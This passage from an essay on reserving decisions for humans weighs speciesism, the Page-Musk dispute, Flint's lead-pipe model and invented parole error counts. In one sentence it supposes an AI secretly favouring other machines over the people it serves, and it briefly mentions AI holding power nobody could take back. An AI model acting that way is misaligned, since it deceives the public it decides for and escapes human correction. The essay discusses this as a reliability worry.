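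One objection is that an ability someone never had seems a strange basis for their status. Kagan can reply that people do find such a lack significant, since they regard the child's condition as a misfortune but don't pity a mouse for being unable to read. It is less clear which possibilities count. Engineers could have trained almost any large AI model differently, and if the result had been a person, it is hard to say whether it would have been the same model or a different one. Until someone settles that question, we can't use Kagan's view to decide how to treat some AI systems. The view doesn't support reserving decisions for humans as such, because an AI that was a person would count as fully as we do.

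### Page, Musk and the public dispute

Outside philosophy, the best-known accusation of speciesism comes from an argument between Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX. The New York Times report *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) places it at Musk's 44th birthday party in Napa Valley in July 2015. Page said humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and many kinds of intelligence would compete until the best won. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity. Page then called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future.

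The reporters spoke to two people who had been at the party. The insult also appears in an earlier book, *Life 3.0* (2017), where the physicist Max Tegmark explains it as treating some life forms as inferior just because they are based on silicon and not carbon.

The accounts differ in places. Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* reports that Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk puts the argument at a birthday party in 2013. Musk gave a more dramatic version in April 2026, when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* reports his testimony that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had answered that this would be fine as long as AI survived. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes him telling the court that OpenAI exists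 because of the insult.

There is fairly good evidence that Page used the word. His supposed indifference to human extinction is less certain, because this version comes from Musk, who had a motive to sharpen the contrast. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) describes how Musk presented himself in court as a guardian of AI safety and how OpenAI's lawyer challenged that picture.

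In an earlier telling, quoted in Fortune (2023), Musk replied to Page, "what team are you on Larry?" Williams ends with almost the same question. But Musk and Page were arguing about whether AI would destroy humanity, and perhaps about how much that would matter. Someone can like humanity as much as Musk says he does and still want its courts to make fewer mistakes.

*It’s OK to be biased towards humans*, a forum post, defends Musk's side of the argument in more detail. It begins with the dispute over AI-generated art, in which companies say their models learn from pictures as human artists do, and artists reply that the models only copy. The post points out that both sides assume a machine with human-like abilities would be entitled to human treatment. It rejects that assumption, so its defence does not depend on denying that machines can learn. It calls the preference for humans a bias,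 but "a fine one", and says putting humans first requires no justification.

The Routleys would say that favouring humans without sufficient justification is what they mean by chauvinism. But the post describes what it values as certain "people-y qualities" that are hard to define, and it finds some of them in animals. It also says that peaceful, friendly aliens would be welcome. If future humans were satisfied enough with an AI to entrust it with their future, the post says, that would be their choice. So even this open defence of bias doesn't require humans to keep every decision.

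Some people on the other side want AI to take over government. Tech Policy Press's *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* criticizes the idea of a "Worthy Successor", an AI so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly prefer it to humanity as a ruler. Moral value isn't a reason to give someone power, as the earlier case of babies showed, though capability may be. Defenders of human rule make a similar mistake if they argue that humans should decide because humans matter most.

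### From human interests to human rule

Species partiality is a reason to put human interests first, but it leaves open who should look after them. A father who puts his daughter before everyone else finds her the best surgeon he can rather than operating on her himself.

The earlier formula makes the point more exactly. Let *h* and *m* again be the value of the human's and the machine's decisions, and suppose that these decisions affect only humans. Someone partial to humans gives every human interest extra weight, so they multiply both values by some number *k* greater than 1. For them, the advantage of letting the machine decide is

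*k* × (*m* − *h*).

In the bail example, the machine's lead of 40 correct rulings is worth 40 to an impartial person and 120 to someone who counts human interests three times as heavily. As long as the machine is better, caring more about humans strengthens the case for using it.

The calculation can change when a decision also affects non-humans. An AI that gave a pig's interests the same weight as a human's might close factory farms, and someone partial to humans could object. But their objection would apply equally to a human minister who agreed with Singer, and it would not apply to an AI that put human interests first. They might also fear that an AI would secretly favour other machines over people. That worry is serious, but it is a reliability ground because it concerns how well the AI would serve humans.

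For partiality to favour human rule, humans must also have an interest in making decisions themselves, apart from their interest in good results. People have such interests. A marathon runner doesn't want a taxi to the finishing line, and people still enjoy playing chess although computers play it far better. If judging one another is part of a good human life, a machine can't provide that part by judging for us.

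The comparison fails in one respect, because a chess player suffers for her own bad moves, while a judge's mistakes can send someone else to jail. The defendant could fairly object that the purpose of his trial isn't to give the judge a fulfilling life.

The interest in running one's own affairs is a better candidate because someone accused of chauvinism can share it. Adults may choose their own careers even if an adviser would choose better. Many people in colonies wanted independence, and would still have wanted it even if shown that the empire governed more efficiently. Someone who values self-government can be partial to humans and still reject a machine that decides better.

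Self-government doesn't depend on species, though. These people rejected empires run by humans because they wanted their own people to govern. An AI, like a foreign official, would be an outsider because it isn't a member of that people. If artificial persons ever became citizens, their decisions could be part of a people's self-government too.

A comparison would show how much weight someone puts on species itself. Suppose a country can correct the same 40 bail rulings by appointing foreign judges or by using an AI, on identical terms, and can end either arrangement at any time. A person who cares only about self-government should object equally to both. If they would accept the foreign judges but refuse the AI, they must have another reason. Perhaps nobody can blame the AI, or it can't explain its rulings. If they would still refuse an AI with no such shortcomings, their remaining reason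 is partiality towards their own species.

A defender might say that humanity as a whole is a people when it faces something that isn't human. Williams's aliens make this plausible, because the former rulers and subjects of an empire might well unite against them. This kind of self-government does rest on species. It is a good reason for humans to keep control of decisions that concern all of them, such as whether AI systems should ever hold power that nobody could take back, but a weak reason to insist that a human decide a bail hearing in Ohio, since most of humanity has no part in that decision.

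## Weighing a surviving reason against the cost of worse decisions

Reasons such as accountability and self-government don't depend on species, so a rule based on them isn't arbitrary. But they can still be too weak to justify the worse decisions the rule leads to. The earlier case of Flint, Michigan, shows how much people can lose by dropping a better method for a reason that has nothing to do with species.

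Thousands of homes in Flint got their water through lead pipes, and nobody knew which ones, because the city's records were incomplete and often wrong. Volunteer computer scientists built a model that predicted where the lead was, mainly from each home's age, value and location. In 2018 a new contractor, the engineering firm AECOM, discarded the predictions. The table uses figures from Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019).

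| Period and area | Homes checked | Hazardous pipes found | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole city to the end of 2017, with the model | 8,833 | 6,228 | 70% |
| Whole city in 2018, without it | 10,531 | 1,567 | 15% |
| Fifth Ward, January to August 2018 | 163 | 156 | 96% |
| Second Ward, January to August 2018 | 1,220 | 46 | 4% |

The model doesn't account for the whole difference, because the earlier crews had worked where lead was most common. But the later crews also dug in the wrong places. According to *Getting the Lead Out* (Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz, 2020), crews dug 1,565 times in the five precincts with the most digging in 2018 and found hazardous pipes less than a tenth of the time. In the five precincts where the model predicted the most lead, they dug only 74 times and found it almost every time. Webb and colleagues helped build the model, but they took these counts from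 public records.

The city paid contractors $5,000 for each pipe they replaced and $3,000 for each hole that revealed a safe one. If *r* is the hit rate, each replacement costs

$5,000 + $3,000 × (1/*r* − 1).

That comes to about $6,300 at a hit rate of 70% and $22,000 at 15%. After a lawsuit, the city went back to the model in 2019, and the hit rate nearly recovered.

The city's reasons concerned fairness and trust. Residents had asked why crews dug up a neighbour's pipes and not theirs, and officials didn't want to tell a council member that there was no work in their district. AECOM's project manager doubted that people would trust a computer model's prediction that their pipes were safe, which was reasonable in a city where officials had dismissed complaints about foul water. But the city's choice meant that families in the Fifth Ward kept their lead pipes for longer while crews dug up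 copper ones in the Second Ward.

### Is there a right to a human decision?

Huq mentions Flint at the start of *A Right to a Human Decision*, in which he rejects four kinds of reason for a general right to a human decision:

- **Accuracy.** The state owes people a process with an acceptable error rate, not a correct result every time. Machines often make fewer errors.
- **The interests of the person affected.** People may want to take part in the decision or offer reasons of their own. Huq replies that it can be more humiliating to face an official who ranks you in a few minutes, and may dislike you, than to face a machine.
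- **How the state acts.** People may expect the state to give reasons and to treat them as individuals. But police stop people in the street, and the Supreme Court refuses to hear cases, without giving reasons. Huq adds that the designers of a machine put reasons into it beforehand, when they choose its goals and data.
- **Wider effects.** Machines may concentrate power, or people may trust them too much. Audits and direct limits on power would deal with this better than a right that each person has to assert alone.

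Huq would replace the general right to a human decision with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, but his replies work less well against a narrower rule. Police officers often give no reasons, but that doesn't show that a prisoner whom the state refuses to release has no claim to reasons. Also, reasons that are each too weak to support a general right might together justify a human decision in one kind of case.

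Huq's exception for morally charged judgments is based on the limits of the technology rather than on anyone's rights, and it is hard to tell where it applies. Huq treats parole, the supervised early release of prisoners, as a matter of prediction, but a parole board also makes a moral judgment when it asks whether someone has served long enough for what they did.

In The Regulatory Review, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese reads Huq's argument as supporting a right to a better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. He thinks people may one day demand a right to machine decisions. He writes that if machines work better "along relevant dimensions", there is at least a prima facie case against a right to a worse human decision.

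Someone can accept a right to a better decision and still ask for a human to decide parole, if they think that having a fellow citizen decide is "relevant" to how good the decision is. Under Coglianese's argument, that person must then say how much better it makes the decision and how many mistakes that would be worth.

### How much better is the machine?

In Flint, digging a hole showed whether the model was right. Nobody can check a bail decision so directly, but *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) offers a way to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. The study, published in a journal in 2018, is the source of the New York estimates cited earlier of how far an algorithm could cut jailing or crime.

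The method relied on courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random, and on some judges being more lenient than others. Defendants whom only a strict judge would jail therefore resembled some whom a lenient judge had released, and the records showed what the released defendants did. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried a range of assumptions about what they would have done if released.

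Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out another advantage of the setting, that the algorithm's objective was roughly the same as the judges', because the law required these judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee or be arrested again. The judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk nearly as often as those with a 48% risk. The algorithm could also have reduced the proportion of black and Hispanic people in jail. But these were simulations in which the court always followed the algorithm's recommendation.

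Later work has made the picture less clear. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges care about and found that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. Replacing human decisions where those mistakes occurred improved the results, but whether replacing all of them did so depended on what the public wanted from bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) studied the Public Safety Assessment, a simple score that American courts use, and found that it did worse than the judges because it would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often.

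Giving judges such scores as advice has had modest effects at most. *Triage Score* (2026) describes a trial in Utah that randomized whether the judge saw the score's recommendation for each defendant. The paper's method uses the trial to estimate how good decisions would be if made by judges alone, by judges with the score, or by the score alone. A legislature could ask for a comparison like this before it reserved a decision for humans or handed it to a machine. The advantage of a purpose-built algorithm in New York is weak evidence of how well a cheaper score bought by another court would work.

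### Ten thousand parole decisions

An invented example helps show how strong a reason for human decision-makers would have to be. Suppose a state makes 10,000 parole decisions a year, and both sides agree that human panels make 900 serious errors and an AI would make 600. Of the panels' 300 extra errors, 200 add a year in prison for someone who would have lived peacefully outside, and the other 100 release someone who goes on to injure a stranger badly.

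Keeping the panels therefore results in 200 years of needless imprisonment and 100 serious injuries each year. Spread over 10,000 decisions, that is about one week in prison for each prisoner and a 1% chance that a stranger is seriously injured. In the earlier formula, *w* has to be worth at least that much in each case.

The first reason to weigh is accountability, in the sense of answering with reasons. A prisoner might well accept an extra week in prison in return for a panel that studied his case and explained its decision, but he would be foolish to accept it for a panel that spent ten minutes on him and sent a standard letter. People who get parole also have less need of an explanation. If half the prisoners are refused and only they benefit, the harm per useful explanation doubles to about two extra weeks in prison and a 2% chance that a released prisoner injures a stranger. The injured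 strangers get very little in return, because although they might like to know why a panel released their attacker, they would surely prefer not to have been attacked.

Shared vulnerability is supposed to benefit the whole community, because citizens then judge one another under laws that bind them all. If the state had five million adults and they shared the harm equally, each would spend 21 minutes a year in a cell and run a 1 in 50,000 risk of serious injury. Many people would think that a fair exchange for self-government. Citizens put up with jury service, which takes far longer.

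As with bail, though, the burden would fall unequally. Two hundred prisoners, who in many places can't vote, would each lose a year, whereas jury service takes a few days from many people.

When a member of the moral community decides prisoners' cases, every prisoner, including those who are released, is judged by someone who can recognize him as an equal. The value of this is hard to measure, though some prisoners would value it highly. However, a man who spends a needless year in prison can complain that the same community owed him its best effort to avoid that mistake. The strangers hurt by released prisoners are also members of the community, and nobody asked them whether they accepted the risk of worse decisions.

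A defender can add these benefits together, since one panel could provide them all, but must not count anything twice. If a panel member sits down with a prisoner and explains why he can't go home yet, that is both an answer with reasons and much of the recognition he wants.

This shows that the answer depends on what the panels really do and on whether the people harmed by worse decisions are also the people who benefit from the panels, though it doesn't give an exact value for *w*. On these figures, I expect that many refused prisoners would accept worse decisions in exchange for a good panel but not a bad one, and that the injured strangers would hardly ever accept them for either.

 

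### Getting the same good more cheaply

Before accepting 300 errors for the sake of a benefit, a state should check whether it can get the same benefit with fewer errors. *The right to human decision* distinguishes three forms of this right. People could contest an AI's decision before a human reviewer, opt out and have a human decide from the start, or live under a rule that excludes machines from that kind of decision. Only the last forces a human decision on people who don't want one.

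European law already uses the mildest form of reserving decisions for humans. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), where the GDPR permits fully automated decisions, Article 22(3) gives people the right to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the part that certain high-risk systems played in a decision. The same survey cites Edwards and Veale's (2017) warning that even an accurate explanation does little for someone who can't use it to challenge the result.

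The next table applies some of these arrangements to the invented parole system.

| Arrangement | Serious errors per 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|
| Human panels decide every case | 900 |
| The AI decides, and a named official answers for the system | 600 |
| The AI decides, and prisoners can appeal to a human | 570 to 630 |
| Each prisoner chooses, and one in five picks a panel | 660 |

Suppose human reviewers change 150 decisions on appeal. If they are right in 90 cases and wrong in 60, they remove a net 30 errors, and if those numbers are reversed, they add 30. The last row assumes that prisoners who choose a panel are no harder to judge than the others.

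Making a named official answerable for the system's decisions gives people someone to blame or dismiss without making those decisions less accurate. Anyone who wants human panels only for that purpose should accept the official instead. But as discussed earlier, the official can't tell a prisoner why the system refused him. An appeal comes closer to giving him an answer, as long as the reviewer considers the case afresh, gives reasons and can change the result.

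Appeals can also do harm. Huq cites studies in which probation officers made risk assessments less accurate by overriding a risk tool. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* warns that individual appeals may increase the number of errors and tend to favour people who are better off. It recommends instead letting people complain that the whole system is faulty.

That remedy would do little for Catherine Taylor, whose story Huq takes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An automated background check wrongly flagged Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and she lost her chance of federal housing assistance. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person investigated. An appeal could correct errors like this at little risk if the reviewer corrected the facts and reran the system.

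Wider appeals make sense where the system lacks information that matters. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives missing information, including morally relevant information, as a reason for human discretion. But it also describes research in which a simple rule with a few cues accurately predicted British judges' bail decisions. A human hearing gives a prisoner the chance to mention something unusual, but doesn't guarantee that anyone will take it into account. Reviewers also differ in skill. In one group of American bail judges, 90% did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it and 10% did better. A state could therefore keep records and send appeals to the reviewers who do better than the algorithm.

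Letting prisoners choose has the advantage that those who value a human decision bear much of the harm from its errors themselves. Some would prefer the machine. Coglianese mentions eBay's automated system for settling disputes, whose users are apparently more likely to return to the site than customers who never had a dispute. But a prisoner who picks a panel also puts other people at risk. In the table, such choices add 60 errors, of which 20 are injuries to strangers if the proportions stay the same. A state might therefore offer the choice only where a wrong release would do little harm.

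If one of these arrangements would provide the benefit equally well, insisting on a human decision in every case is evidence of chauvinism, though not proof. Someone who insists on it may not have thought of the alternative, or may fear that reviewers would have too little time and would approve whatever the machine recommended. The remedy for that fear is more reviewers and published figures on how often appeals succeed. Someone who would still reject a well-run appeal has to name a benefit that it fails to provide. If a prisoner asks for the AI and the state refuses on the ground that respect for him requires a human, the state makes him run a higher risk of a needless year in prison to give him a benefit he has declined.

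### Why pipes and parole come out differently

Choosing where to dig doesn't pass judgment on anyone, so homeowners in Flint had no reason to want a human to choose their street, apart from doubts about the model and a wish for fair treatment. The city could have met both concerns by digging first where the model predicted lead and checking the other homes afterwards. It eventually checked many of them. *Governor Whitmer, Mayor Sheldon and state officials mark milestone* (2026), a statement from Michigan's environment department (EGLE), reports that crews had excavated almost 32,000 properties and replaced roughly 11,600 lines by the time they removed the last known active lead line on July 31, 2026.

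The main issue in 2018 was therefore who should go first. An official who understood this, had good evidence that the model worked, and still insisted that a human choose the streets would be open to the charge of chauvinism. The charge does not fit the real officials, who made a serious mistake while trying to treat neighbourhoods alike and reassure people who had good reason for distrust.

A human parole decision can give the prisoner something he has reason to want. The board may be judging him as well as predicting what he will do, and if it refuses him, he has a claim to know why. Its mistakes are also harder to detect than a copper pipe. A state could reasonably give refused prisoners a full human review even if this added 30 errors to the AI's 600. To justify keeping panels for every case, with 300 more errors, the state would need evidence that neither review nor choice could give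 prisoners what the panels do.

The verdict on parole also depends on how many fewer errors the AI makes than the panels. If the AI made 880 errors instead of 600, using the panels would keep each prisoner in prison about half a day longer on average, and the state could reasonably keep them. If the AI made only 100, reviewers would have few mistakes to correct and many chances to add new ones, so even the appeals might be hard to defend.
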